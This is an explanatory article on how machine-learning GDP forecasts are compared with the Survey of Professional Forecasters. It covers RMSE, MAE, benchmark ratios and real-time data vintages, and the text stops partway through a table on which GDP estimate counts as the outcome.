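# Comparing machine-learning GDP forecasts with the Survey of Professional Forecasters: RMSE, MAE and the Diebold-Mariano test

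## What exactly is being compared?

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces over some period, and real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation. The growth rate of real GDP is probably the most watched number about any economy, but the United States government doesn't publish its first estimate for a quarter until about a month after the quarter ends. Central banks, finance ministries and companies have to act before then, so they rely on forecasts.

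For the United States, the usual benchmark is the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia (the Philadelphia Fed). Studies compare it with machine-learning models, which learn a forecasting rule from past data instead of taking one from economic theory. A typical study collects forecasts from both for the same quarters, compares them with the actual outcomes, averages the size of the errors and reports which side was more accurate.

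### The number both sides forecast

American statistics state quarterly growth at an annual rate, which is the growth a whole year would show if all four quarters matched this one:

growth = 100 × [(this quarter's GDP ÷ last quarter's GDP)⁴ − 1]

*Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (Chinn, 2026) gives growth of 4.3 percent for the third quarter of 2026, from the government's second estimate. This is an annualized rate. The economy grew about 1.06 percent during the quarter, which compounds to roughly 4.3 percent over four quarters.

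Some papers report errors at annual rates and others at quarterly rates. A miss of 1 percentage point at an annual rate is about a quarter of a point at a quarterly rate, so an average error of 2 in one paper and 0.5 in another can describe the same performance. Mixing growth formulas causes a smaller distortion. The Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions* specify the compounding formula above and rule out the continuous version, which takes 400 times the change in the logarithm of GDP. For the third quarter of 2026, the logarithm version gives 4.2 instead of 4.3, so mixing the two would give one forecaster a tenth of a point of error that comes only from the formula.

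### The survey

The Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters* page traces the survey to 1968, when the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research ran it; the Philadelphia Fed took over in 1990. The Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters Documentation* (2021) records two irregularities that affect a study whose comparison goes back to the 1970s. Before the third quarter of 1981, the survey did not include real output, so the figures in today's files for those years are the panel's forecasts of nominal output divided by its forecasts of prices. The handover also came too late to hold the round for the second quarter of 1990 on time, so that round has nine respondents, who sent in dated forecasts from three months before.

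The panelists are professional forecasters. Those thanked by name in the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) include economists at Morgan Stanley, Wells Fargo, Moody's Analytics and the University of Michigan, as well as several people with one-person consultancies, although outsiders can't link names to forecasts. The panel had 37 members in the *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), 33 in the *Second Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) and 32 in the third-quarter survey in August. Most panelists use statistical models and then adjust the output by judgment, so the comparison is not purely between humans and machines.

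The Philadelphia Fed sends out the questionnaire on the day the government publishes its first GDP estimate for the previous quarter, at the end of January, April, July or October. Answers are due about ten days later, toward the middle of the quarter's second month, and the results come out about three days after the deadline. The monthly employment report nearly always comes out between the questionnaire and the deadline, so panelists usually have one month of job figures for the quarter they are forecasting. This gives them an advantage over a model whose data stop at the end of the previous quarter. Jacobs (2026), in *Examining the Beliefs of Professional Forecasters*, found that news about the unemployment rate is particularly important when professionals revise their forecasts of GDP growth.

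Each panelist forecasts the current quarter and the next four. In the most recent round, November 2026, these were the fourth quarter of 2026 and all four quarters of 2027. *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth* (Chinn, 2026) plots the median path and summarizes it as continued growth with a low probability of a quarter of negative growth.

Nobody can score the November forecasts yet, but the August round can be scored for one quarter. Its median forecast for GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.5 percent. The government first estimated growth at 3.4 percent, then raised that by 0.9 points, as Chinn noted, to 4.3 percent. The forecast error, which is the outcome minus the forecast, was therefore 0.9 points on the first estimate and 1.8 on the second. Because a single revision can double the error, a study has to specify which version of GDP it scores forecasts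 against.

The Philadelphia Fed warns that some researchers call the current-quarter forecast one step ahead, while others call it zero steps ahead or a nowcast (a forecast of the quarter in progress). The August forecast of 2.5 percent was one quarter ahead counting from the last published quarter, but zero quarters ahead counting from the survey quarter.

### Why the median, and why a crowd

The Philadelphia Fed publishes both the panel's mean and its median, but it emphasizes the median, and researchers mostly do the same, because a single typing error can distort the mean. Suppose five panelists expect growth of 2.1, 2.3, 2.5, 2.6 and 2.5 percent, but the last one types 25 instead of 2.5. The mean jumps to 6.9 percent, while the median stays at 2.5. *Battle of the Forecasts* (Mboup and Wurtzel, 2018) tested whether using the median reduces accuracy. In 420 significance tests covering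 six variables and several periods and horizons, the mean was significantly more accurate in 69 and the median in 25. For real GDP, the counts were eight and five. The differences were usually under 5 percent of the typical error, so the choice hardly matters for accuracy, and the median is safer.

Between 70 and 80 percent of respondents report GDP as a level in dollars rather than a growth rate, and the Philadelphia Fed converts the remaining answers to levels. It then takes the median level for each quarter and computes growth from one median to the next. The result can differ from the median of the panelists' own growth rates, because the panelist with the median level in one quarter may not have it in the next. Rebuilding the published numbers from individual answers therefore requires taking the medians before computing growth. Doelp and Mboup compare the two measures in *Battle of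 the Forecasts*, a companion brief with the same main title.

Pooling thirty-odd forecasts does a good deal more than catch typing errors. Each panelist's miss has a part that everyone shares (nobody saw the oil shock coming) and a part peculiar to that panelist (an odd assumption about inventories). If the peculiar parts are independent of each other, averaging N forecasts leaves the shared part alone and divides the variance of the other by N:

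variance of the average's error = shared variance + individual variance ÷ N

If both parts have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a single forecaster's typical error is about 2.1 points. The typical error falls to 1.52 for an average of 32 forecasters and 1.50 for an average of a thousand. Nearly all of the gain comes from the first couple of dozen forecasters, and adding more can't bring the error below 1.5. The formula is for the mean, but the median behaves similarly.

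In *The Wisdom of the Crowd?* (2026), Weitz and three colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta compared the professional forecasters with the CFO Survey, a poll of company finance executives. The executives disagreed with each other about three times as much as the professionals did, and individually they made larger errors. But a test found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the executives' pooled forecast and the professionals', though this does not show that the two were equally accurate. Weitz and his 3 colleagues also varied the number of respondents at random within each quarter. The pooled error shrank with an elasticity of −0.17, which means that doubling the number of respondents cut the error by about 11 percent. If all errors were individual, doubling would cut it by 29 percent. They conclude that shared errors, rather than the number of respondents,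 limit accuracy.

The median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters is hard for a machine-learning model to beat because the individual forecasters' errors mostly cancel out. To beat it by any margin, the model more or less has to avoid an error that the forecasters share.

### The models

All the models start from the same kind of table, with one row for each past quarter. All but the last column hold things a forecaster could have known at the time, such as recent GDP growth, interest rates, building permits and new claims for unemployment benefits. The last column holds the GDP growth that followed. Training means searching for a rule that predicts the last column from the others.

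A random forest is a large collection of decision trees. To grow one tree, the program finds the single split that best separates strong quarters from weak ones, for example whether benefit claims rose by more than 10 percent. It then splits each group again until the groups are small. The tree's forecast for a new quarter is the average growth of the past quarters in the group it falls into. Dropping a handful of quarters from the data can change all of a single tree's splits, so the program grows several hundred trees and averages their forecasts. Each tree uses a random redraw of the quarters and considers a random subset of the columns at each split. As with averaging a crowd of forecasters, this cancels some individual errors, but not the ones the trees share because they are grown from the same history. Because every forecast is an average of past outcomes, a random forest cannot forecast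 a fall in GDP deeper than the worst one in its training data, and the fall in the spring of 2020 was deeper than any before it in the quarterly record.

Gradient boosting builds trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors left by the previous ones. *LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026), a paper on adapting the method to macroeconomic data, describes the procedure. The program first forecasts the historical average for every quarter, say 3 percent. It then computes the residuals, which are the outcomes minus the current forecasts, so a quarter in which GDP shrank by 1 percent has a residual of −4. It fits a shallow tree to the residuals and adds a small fraction of that tree's output to the forecast. If the tree puts this quarter in a group with an average residual of −3, and the fraction is one tenth, the forecast moves from 3 to 2.7. The program repeats this with new residuals, often hundreds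 of times. The steps are small because large ones would fit the noise in individual quarters. Too many repetitions also fit that noise, but more slowly.

In a neural network, the columns feed into a layer of units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The GDP forecast is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. The weights start out random. The training program measures the error in the forecasts for past quarters, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this thousands of times. The nonlinear functions let the network represent curved relationships and interactions, such as interest rates that matter more when debt is high. The drawback is that even a small network, with 200 inputs and one layer of 32 units, has 6,465 weights.

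Those 6,465 weights have to be estimated from about 250 outcomes. The standard American data set, FRED-QD, starts in 1959, which made 250 quarters by 2021 and makes about 270 now. It has more than 200 columns, so there are nearly as many predictors as quarters before anyone adds past values of each. Machine-learning methods became known for their results on tasks with thousands or millions of examples. Even the figure of 250 overstates how much information the data contain, since neighbouring quarters resemble each other and the period includes only nine recessions, when a flexible model might have most to offer. With so many candidate rules and so few cases, some rules will fit the past very well by luck. Modellers have remedies (small steps, early stopping, averaging over many training runs), but all of them work by limiting the model's flexibility.

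Trees are also inefficient at fitting linear relationships. Suppose growth next quarter is 1.8 plus 0.3 times growth this quarter, plus noise. A linear regression only has to estimate two numbers to capture this. A tree approximates the line with steps, using one forecast for growth below zero, another for growth between zero and 1 percent, and so on. More steps follow the line more closely but leave fewer quarters for estimating each one. Dividing 250 quarters equally among eight steps leaves about 31 per step, and if growth varies around the line with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the average on each step is typically off by about half a point. Goulet Coulombe describes a familiar outcome in which a researcher feeds a big panel of predictors into a random forest and is "thoroughly defeated by a four-lag autoregression."

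At every boosting step, *LGB+* fits both a tree and a straight line in one predictor, which can be estimated from little data, and keeps whichever does better on quarters left out of that step. In 2007–2019, the largest gains over an autoregression were for unemployment one quarter ahead, where the typical error fell by 33 percent, and for industrial production, where it fell by 12 percent. Most of these gains came from the straight-line part. GDP was one of the six targets but was not among the largest gains. After the pandemic, the straight-line part made forecasts of several measures of real activity worse, because it predicted a recession after the 2022 interest-rate rises and none came.

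The standard benchmark in these comparisons is an autoregression (AR), which forecasts GDP growth using only its own recent values. The rule above, 1.8 plus 0.3 times the latest growth, is an AR with one lag, and a four-lag version uses the last four quarters. After a quarter of 4.3 percent growth, the one-lag rule forecasts 3.1 percent for the next quarter. Applying the rule to that forecast gives 2.7 percent for the quarter after, and later forecasts approach the rule's long-run average of about 2.6 percent. Researchers often divide a model's error by the AR's error over the same quarters, so a ratio below 1 means the model was more accurate than the AR. It doesn't show that the model beats the survey, which is harder to beat because panelists know last quarter's growth and much more.

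### Training on one stretch of history, scoring on another

A model's fit to its training data is very weak evidence that it forecasts well. A decision tree with enough splits can put every past quarter in its own group and reproduce history perfectly, but it will still forecast badly. Researchers therefore score models out of sample, on quarters not used in training. The training quarters form the estimation window, and the quarters over which researchers average the forecast errors form the evaluation window.

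Researchers usually test a model by simulating the forecasts it would have made in the past. For example, they might use 2007 to 2019 as the evaluation window for a model that forecasts current-quarter GDP. For February 2007, they train the model on data up to the end of 2006 and forecast the first quarter of 2007. They then compare this forecast with the government's first estimate, published at the end of April, and record the error. For May, they add the first quarter to the training data, retrain the model from scratch, and forecast the second quarter.

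| Forecast date | Expanding estimation window | Rolling estimation window (100 quarters) | Quarter to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2007 | 1960 Q1 – 2006 Q4 | 1982 Q1 – 2006 Q4 | 2007 Q1 |
| May 2007 | 1960 Q1 – 2007 Q1 | 1982 Q2 – 2007 Q1 | 2007 Q2 |
| August 2007 | 1960 Q1 – 2007 Q2 | 1982 Q3 – 2007 Q2 | 2007 Q3 |
| … | … | … | … |
| November 2019 | 1960 Q1 – 2019 Q3 | 1994 Q4 – 2019 Q3 | 2019 Q4 |

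An expanding window keeps every old quarter, so in this example the training data grow from 188 quarters to 239. A rolling window drops the oldest quarter each time a new one arrives. This can help when the economy changes, because a model trained on the inflationary 1970s may learn patterns that no longer apply. But it also discards data when these methods already have little, and by November 2019 the training data for the rolling model in the table exclude the recession of 1990–91. *LGB+* uses an expanding window. Any tuning must also use only data available at each forecast date. In that paper, Goulet Coulombe re-estimates even a final rescaling of the forecasts at each date, using only the training data.

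The survey's panelists made their forecasts at the time, with whatever methods and information they had, so the researcher can look them up instead of reconstructing them. The models and the survey are evaluated over the same short window. Thirteen years of quarterly forecasts yield 52 errors at each horizon for each model and for the survey. A researcher who wants more errors has to start the evaluation earlier, which leaves even less data for training the earliest models.

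## What do RMSE and MAE measure, and when do they disagree?

Fifty-two errors on each side are too many to compare by eye, so researchers boil each set down to one average. The two usual choices are the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE). If the forecast errors over n quarters are e₁, e₂, … eₙ, then:

MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) ÷ n

RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) ÷ n]

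The MAE is the average absolute error, and the RMSE is the square root of the average squared error. Both are in percentage points, the same unit as growth. The mean squared error (MSE) omits the square root, which makes it easier to use in algebra but harder to interpret, because it is in squared percentage points. Converting quarterly growth rates to annual rates multiplies the MAE and RMSE by about 4, but the MSE by about 16.

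Squaring gives large errors extra weight. When the GDP revision doubled the error of the survey's August 2026 forecast from 0.9 to 1.8 points, that quarter's contribution to the sum of absolute errors also doubled, but its contribution to the sum of squared errors quadrupled, from 0.81 to 3.24.

### One bad quarter

Suppose the survey misses by 1 point in each of eight quarters, while a model misses by half a point in seven of them and by 3 points in the other.

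| | Survey | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes of the errors | 1 in all eight quarters | 0.5 in seven quarters, 3 in one |
| Sum of absolute errors | 8 | 6.5 |
| MAE | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Sum of squared errors | 8 | 10.75 |
| RMSE | 1.00 | 1.16 |

The model has the lower MAE but the higher RMSE because one bad quarter accounts for 46 percent of its total absolute error and 84 percent of its total squared error. A 3-point miss counts as much as six half-point misses in the MAE and as much as thirty-six in the RMSE.

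RMSE and MAE disagree whenever the model's worst miss is between 2.5 and 4.5 points. Below that range the model does better on both measures, and above it the model does worse on both. A 3-point miss is not far-fetched, because at an annual rate it is only about three quarters of a point of actual growth during the quarter.

The RMSE is never smaller than the MAE, and the two are equal only when all the errors have the same size, as the survey's do here. The squared RMSE equals the squared MAE plus the variance of the error sizes. The RMSE is about 1.25 times the MAE for normally distributed errors, and 1.43 times the MAE for the model above. When a paper reports both measures in percentage points, dividing the RMSE by the MAE is a quick way to check whether a few quarters dominate the result.

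### Bias and variance

The mean squared error also splits exactly into two parts:

MSE = (average error)² + variance of the errors

The bias is the average error, with its sign. Since the error is the outcome minus the forecast, a positive bias means the forecasts were too low on average. The survey's eight 1-point misses give an RMSE of 1 whatever their signs. If growth was above the forecast all eight times, the bias is 1 and the variance of the errors is zero, and adding a point to every forecast would have made them perfect. If growth was above the forecast four times and below it four times, the bias is zero, the variance is 1, and no constant adjustment would have helped.

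A bias is the easier fault to repair, provided that it persists. But it has to be large before it does much to the RMSE. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, a bias of half a point raises the RMSE only from 2.00 to 2.06. (Machine-learning textbooks use "bias" and "variance" for a related but different split, which describes how a model's forecast would change if it trained on a different sample of data.)

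### Two measures, two best forecasts

The choice between RMSE and MAE affects how much outliers count, and it can also change which forecast is best. A forecaster who wants a low RMSE and one who wants a low MAE should sometimes publish different numbers, even if they agree completely about the economy.

Growth plausibly has a skewed distribution, since recessions are rare but can be deep. Suppose everyone agrees that next quarter has a 10 percent chance of −5 percent growth, and a 30 percent chance each of 2, 3 and 4 percent growth. The mean is then 2.2 percent and the median is 3 percent.

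| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Square root of expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 percent (the mean) | 1.56 | 2.52 |
| 3 percent (the median) | 1.40 | 2.65 |

Each forecast is the best possible one on its own measure but the worse of the two on the other. As before, the expected squared error equals the variance of growth plus the squared distance between the forecast and the mean. The choice of forecast doesn't affect the variance, which is 6.36 here, so forecasting the mean minimizes the expected squared error. Forecasting 3 instead adds 0.8², or 0.64.

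Raising a forecast by a tiny amount moves it closer to every outcome above it and further from every outcome below it, by the same amount each time. This reduces the expected absolute error as long as more than half of the probability lies above the forecast. In the example, 60 percent of the probability lies above 2.2, so the forecast should rise from there. Only 30 percent lies above 3, so it should stop at 3. The best forecast doesn't depend on how far away the outcomes on either side are. If the possible recession were a drop of 15 percent instead of 5, the mean would fall to 1.2 percent, but the median would still be 3.

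*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) calls an error measure consistent for a target, such as the mean or the median, if forecasters minimize their expected score by reporting that target. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. Gneiting argues that scoring a forecast with a measure that doesn't match its target can lead to "grossly misguided inferences."

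He simulates a very volatile asset over 100,000 days. A "statistician" knows how the simulation generates the values and forecasts the true mean each day. An "optimist" always forecasts 5 and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. The statistician has the lowest average squared error, at 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61 and the optimist's 22.73. But the pessimist has the lowest average absolute error, at 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97. This happens because the median forecast minimizes expected absolute error, and the values are so skewed that their median is less than half their mean. Had the statistician known that forecasts would be judged on absolute error and reported the median, the average would have been 0.86. Quarterly GDP growth is nowhere near this skewed, so the example doesn't show how large the problem usually is for GDP forecasts.

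### What the model and the panelists aim at

Machine-learning models are usually trained to minimize squared error, so their forecasts estimate the mean. A random forest's forecast, for example, is an average of past growth. With little data the forecasts only approximate the mean, but RMSE still evaluates them by the criterion used in training. If growth is skewed, MAE puts the same forecasts at a disadvantage. A researcher who cares about MAE can retrain the model to minimize absolute error.

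The panelists' target is much less clear. The Philadelphia Fed's documentation calls their answers "projections". In a passage that Gneiting quotes, Engelberg, Manski and Williams point out that surveys don't specifically ask for means, medians or most likely values, and don't define "best" in "best prediction". Some panelists may report a mean and others a median, and both would be answering properly.

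We can check this because the survey also asks panelists for the probabilities that annual growth will fall in various ranges. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2006), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, compared these probabilities with the same panelists' point forecasts. They found that panelists summarize their own distributions in different ways, and that those who give a favorable summary in one survey tend to do so again in the next. They concluded that surveys should ask for probabilities instead of point forecasts. In the published version, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009) report that most point forecasts are quite close to the center of the forecaster's distribution, and that most of the others give a more favorable view of the economy than the distribution does.

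Part of this optimism could arise because panelists report different statistics as their point forecasts. When the risk of recession pulls the mean below the median, a panelist who reports the median looks optimistic beside one who reports the mean. This can't explain all of the optimism, though, because the authors found that the point forecasts tended to be more favorable than the panelists' own means, medians and most likely values.

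The survey's headline forecast is the median of thirty-odd panelists' answers, which is a separate matter from the median of any one panelist's probability distribution. If every panelist reported a mean, the headline forecast would still be roughly a forecast of the mean.

In the example above, forecasting the median instead of the mean raised the RMSE by about 5 percent, even though both forecasts used the same information. Many published gaps between a model and the survey are no bigger than that, so a model's slightly lower RMSE might reflect only that it was fitted to the measure used to score it.

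Gneiting's remedy is to tell forecasters the error measure in advance or to name the target they should report. Neither is possible for surveys completed decades ago. Reporting both measures, as is common, doesn't fully solve the problem either. Gneiting accepts multiple measures only if they suit the same target, and thinks a contest that uses both squared and absolute error should let each participant submit two forecasts. For models that minimize squared error, RMSE seems the natural main measure and MAE a useful check, as long as the reader remembers that the survey forecasters, unlike the models, weren't given an error measure in advance.

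### Ratios to a benchmark

Relative RMSE is a forecaster's RMSE divided by a benchmark's. A value of 0.90 means the RMSE is 10 percent below the benchmark's. Relative MAE works the same way. The units cancel, so it hardly matters whether a paper uses annual or quarterly rates.

The same survey forecasts have a different relative RMSE against each benchmark. The Philadelphia Fed's *Forecast Error Statistics for the Survey of Professional Forecasters* compares them with several, including an autoregression and a no-change forecast, which carries the latest value forward.

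When a paper gives both the model and the survey relative to an AR, dividing one ratio by the other compares them directly:

(model's RMSE ÷ AR's RMSE) ÷ (survey's RMSE ÷ AR's RMSE) = model's RMSE ÷ survey's RMSE

Dividing the model's ratio by the survey's cancels the AR's error. This works only if both ratios use the same AR, the same quarters and the same GDP figures, so it is not safe to take the two ratios from different papers. Subtracting the ratios gives the gap as a share of the AR's error, which is not the percentage by which the model beat the survey.

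*Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) reports both RMSE and MAE for GDP growth from the second quarter of 2007 to the end of 2019. The results at the shortest horizon, which the paper labels one quarter ahead, include a neural network, the survey and a ridge regression, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients toward zero to handle hundreds of predictors. The last two columns divide each ratio by the survey's.

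| | RMSE relative to AR | MAE relative to AR | RMSE relative to survey | MAE relative to survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Survey | 0.90 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ridge regression | 0.91 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 0.95 |

The MAE ranking is the exact reverse of the RMSE ranking, in which the neural network comes first and the ridge regression last. The RMSE gaps are tiny, and rounding could account for most of them. A printed 0.89 can stand for anything from 0.885 to 0.895, and 0.90 for anything from 0.895 to 0.905, so the neural network's RMSE could be 2 percent below the survey's or practically equal to it. The Diebold-Mariano test addresses whether even a 2 percent gap is more than luck.

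### When the benchmark gets worse

A model's relative RMSE can fall because its own RMSE fell or because the AR's rose. Suppose the AR's RMSE is 2.5 points in one period and the model's is 2.25, for a relative RMSE of 0.90. If the AR's RMSE rises to 4 in the next period and the model's to 2.8, the relative RMSE drops to 0.70, even though the model's forecasts have become less accurate.

Something like this seems to have happened in Goulet Coulombe's results for GDP growth four quarters ahead, the longest horizon. The figures below are relative to the AR. The later period covers the 13 quarters from the start of 2022 to the first quarter of 2025.

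| | RMSE, 2007–2019 | RMSE, 2022–2025 | MAE, 2007–2019 | MAE, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Neural network | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.02 | 0.88 |
| Survey | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The random forest's RMSE matched the AR's in the earlier period and was 35 percent lower in the later one. The MAE figures suggest that this change came from the AR, which is easier to believe than that the random forest, the neural network and the survey all became so much better at once. Relative to the AR's MAE, the random forest's barely changed and the survey's didn't improve at all. A few enormous errors by the AR would produce this pattern, because they would inflate its RMSE far more than its MAE. A plausible cause is that the first forecasts in the later period still had the extreme quarters of 2020 among the AR's four lags.

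Goulet Coulombe's *LGB+* paper gives a similar warning about unemployment and industrial production after the pandemic. When the AR benchmark's forecasts get worse, any model that avoids the worst mistakes gets a better ratio even if its own forecasts haven't improved. The ratios therefore rank the models but are poor evidence that any of them forecast well.

Dividing the random forest's ratio by the survey's removes the AR from the comparison. For 2022–2025, the random forest's RMSE was 14 percent below the survey's, but its MAE was 3 percent above. The two measures still disagree, so the disagreement comes from the forecasts and not the AR. The random forest's errors were larger on average, but it had less severe large errors than the survey.

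Comparing ratios across horizons can lead to the same mistake. In 2022–2025 the survey's relative RMSE was 1.20 one quarter ahead and 0.76 four quarters ahead. The panelists did worse than the AR at the short horizon and better than it at the long one. Because the AR's own error was different at each horizon, this doesn't mean the panelists' forecasts were more accurate a year ahead than a quarter ahead.

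### Percentage errors, and percentages of errors

Businesses often judge forecasts by the absolute percentage error, the size of the error as a percentage of the outcome. In three of the four surveys of business practice that Gneiting collects, between 44 and 52 percent of respondents used it. It makes sense for sales or costs, which are positive and usually far from zero, but it doesn't work for GDP growth. If growth is 4 percent and the forecast was 3, the percentage error is 25 percent. If growth is 0.1 percent and the forecast was 1.1, the same 1-point miss is a 1,000 percent error. At zero growth the measure is undefined, and at negative growth a percentage of the outcome makes little sense.

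Percentage error also favors forecasts that are much too low. The forecaster in the example above averages 512 percent over the two quarters. Someone who always forecasts zero growth has an error of exactly 100 percent in every quarter with nonzero growth, and so scores far better despite using no information. In Gneiting's simulation, the pessimist's average percentage error was about one eighteenth of the statistician's.

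Percentage reductions in RMSE or MAE don't have this problem, because both measures are always positive and rarely close to zero. But the reader needs to know which measure the percentage refers to. If one forecaster's RMSE is 10 percent lower than another's, that forecaster's mean squared error (MSE) is 19 percent lower, because 0.9² is 0.81. For small differences, the percentage reduction in MSE is nearly twice the reduction in RMSE.

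Goulet Coulombe defines a model's "return" over time as its reduction in average loss, here squared error, so the survey's relative RMSE of 0.90 at the shortest horizon becomes a return of 0.19. The paper later uses returns to compare many forecasting problems, and there an RMSE ratio of 0.90 is a return of 10 percent. The survey's relative MAE is 0.93, so its advantage over the AR in 2007–2019 can correctly be described as 7 percent by MAE, 10 percent by RMSE or 19 percent by MSE.

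## How are a model's forecasts matched fairly to the survey's?

An RMSE ratio compares two forecasters fairly only if both forecast the same number from the same information. The survey's conditions are already fixed, since the panelists answered by a certain date, using whatever was public, about the quarters on the questionnaire. The researcher has to match the model's forecasts to those conditions, sometimes decades later and from databases that weren't designed for the purpose. Mistakes are easy to make, and most of them favor the same side in every quarter, so averaging over more quarters doesn't cancel them.

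### What a model may use on the deadline

The November 2026 survey round is an example. The dates of the two GDP releases come from *GDP Price Index* (2026), a page from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP. The dates for the monthly reports and for January are the usual ones.

| Date | What happens | May the model use it? |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October | First estimate of third-quarter GDP growth: 3.4 percent. Questionnaires go out | Yes |
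| Early November | Employment report for October | Yes |
| About 10 November | Deadline for answers | Interest rates and share prices up to this day |
| Mid-November | October figures for consumer prices, industrial production and housing starts | Usually not |
| 25 November | Second estimate of third-quarter growth: 4.3 percent | No |
| End of January 2027 | First estimate of fourth-quarter growth | No, this is the outcome |

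The split between the monthly series comes from Stark's *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2010). Stark considers it reasonable to assume that panelists know interest rates and job figures for the quarter's first month, but not prices, production or housing starts.

If the model's data end in September, it lacks the October job figures that the panelists had, which favors the survey. Using the fourth-quarter row of a quarterly database such as FRED-QD is a worse mistake, and it favors the model. That row averages October, November and December, so a model that uses it to "nowcast" fourth-quarter GDP gets two months of job figures that no panelist had. A fair match needs monthly figures, so that the model can use October's without November's and December's.

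Stark's results for unemployment show how much one month of data can matter. Over 1985–2007, the survey's RMSE was roughly 25 to 40 percent lower than those of simple benchmarks that used only quarterly data. The survey's lead shrank considerably when he gave an autoregression the latest monthly figures, including the first month of the current quarter if it came out before the survey's deadline. Much of the survey's apparent skill therefore came from having more recent data. GDP has no official monthly figure to add in the same way, but a model can use monthly jobs data to predict GDP.

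Publication delays also differ between series in the same database. Gross domestic income measures the same economy as GDP by adding up incomes instead of spending, and it usually comes out later. Garciga and Knotek (2017), in *Forecasting GDP Growth with NIPA Aggregates*, dated their model forecasts to the closing day of each survey. In February 2016 that gave them GDP up to the fourth quarter of 2015, but gross domestic income only up to the third. Because the Blue Chip survey, another poll of forecasters, follows a different calendar, they ran a separate exercise for it, with forecasts dated to the first month of the quarter, before the previous quarter's GDP was out.

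The Philadelphia Fed's usual calendar has exceptions. EconomicGreenfield's blog post *Philadelphia Fed* (2025) reports that the fourth-quarter survey of 2025 came out on 17 November. A government shutdown delayed the first estimate of third-quarter growth, 4.3 percent, until 23 December, according to BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)* (2025). The panelists therefore forecast the fourth quarter without knowing the third-quarter figure. A program that assumes last quarter's GDP is always available by the survey deadline would give the model that figure five weeks before it was published.

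The shutdown also left gaps in the October 2025 figures for unemployment and consumer prices. The Philadelphia Fed used interpolated values to complete the 2025 averages on its questionnaire but let panelists substitute their own. Some did, so the panelists did not all base their forecasts of those series on the same past data.

Nobody has a full record of the survey's deadlines before 1990. Stark reports an internal check in which his colleague Calvin Price compared the past values in the survey's files with archived government data. The two matched closely, especially from 1985 on, which suggests that the old schedule resembled the present one. A comparison that starts in 1985 is therefore more reliable than one that starts in 1968.

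### Data as they stood at the time

Matching the dates isn't enough, because GDP figures are revised. In August 2026, panelists forecasting the third quarter had a second-quarter growth figure of 1.5 percent. BEA (2026) reported the same figure in its second estimate later that month. *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (BEA, 2026), published after an annual update of the accounts scheduled for 30 September, gave second-quarter growth as 2.2 percent.

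A researcher who downloads the data today and reruns the August forecast will give the model the revised figure, 2.2. The one-lag autoregression used as an example earlier, 1.8 plus 0.3 times the latest growth, forecasts 2.25 percent from the figure available in August and 2.46 percent from the revised one. The third quarter turned out strong, so the revision moved this forecast in the right direction. Revisions won't always do that, but revised figures draw on fuller records of what happened, so on the whole they ought to help the model.

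A fair comparison uses vintages, which are copies of the data as they stood on a given date. The Philadelphia Fed keeps them in its real-time data set, and the St. Louis Fed keeps them in an archive called ALFRED. For each survey, Stark re-estimated his autoregressions on the most recent 60 quarters of the vintage that was public at the time. Garciga and Knotek had to take some of their vintages for seven measures of output and income from old printed issues of a BEA journal.

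Seven series took that much work, and FRED-QD has more than 200. Many papers, including Goulet Coulombe's *LGB+*, take their predictors from it. A common shortcut is to download the current, revised edition and move the late-published series down by a quarter. Economists call this a pseudo-real-time exercise. It removes figures that were unpublished at the time but keeps later revisions. In the February 2016 example, the shifted row would correctly hold gross domestic income for the third quarter of 2015, but the number would be today's estimate, not the one published at the time.

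How much using today's data overstates a model's accuracy depends on its predictors. Interest rates aren't revised, and Stark describes revisions to the unemployment rate as very minor. The effect is therefore small for a model that relies mostly on those two, but it could be large for one that relies on the components of GDP.

The shortcut of using today's data also removes a second difficulty that real forecasters face. In any real-time vintage, the older quarters have been revised for years, while the last one or two are first estimates. A model trained on that vintage learns mostly from revised figures but has to forecast from first estimates.

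Sydney Ludvigson's *Bias Tracker* publishes machine forecasts of GDP growth four quarters ahead, with downloadable vintages, as a benchmark for the survey's median. It measures the survey's bias as the gap between the survey and the machine forecast made at the time, rather than between the survey and the outcome. This avoids having to choose which GDP figure counts as the outcome, but the measure then depends entirely on the machine forecast using no information that became available later.

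### Which GDP figure counts as the outcome

Most forecast comparisons need an outcome to measure errors against, and GDP growth has several published estimates. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) attributes the rise in the estimate from 3.4 to 4.3 percent mainly to higher figures for investment and consumer spending. If a model had forecast 5 percent and the survey 2.5, the survey would be more accurate measured against the first estimate and the model more accurate measured against the second.

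| Outcome used | Survey's error (forecast 2.5) | Model's error (forecast 5.0) | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate, 3.4 | 0.9 | −1.6 | Survey |
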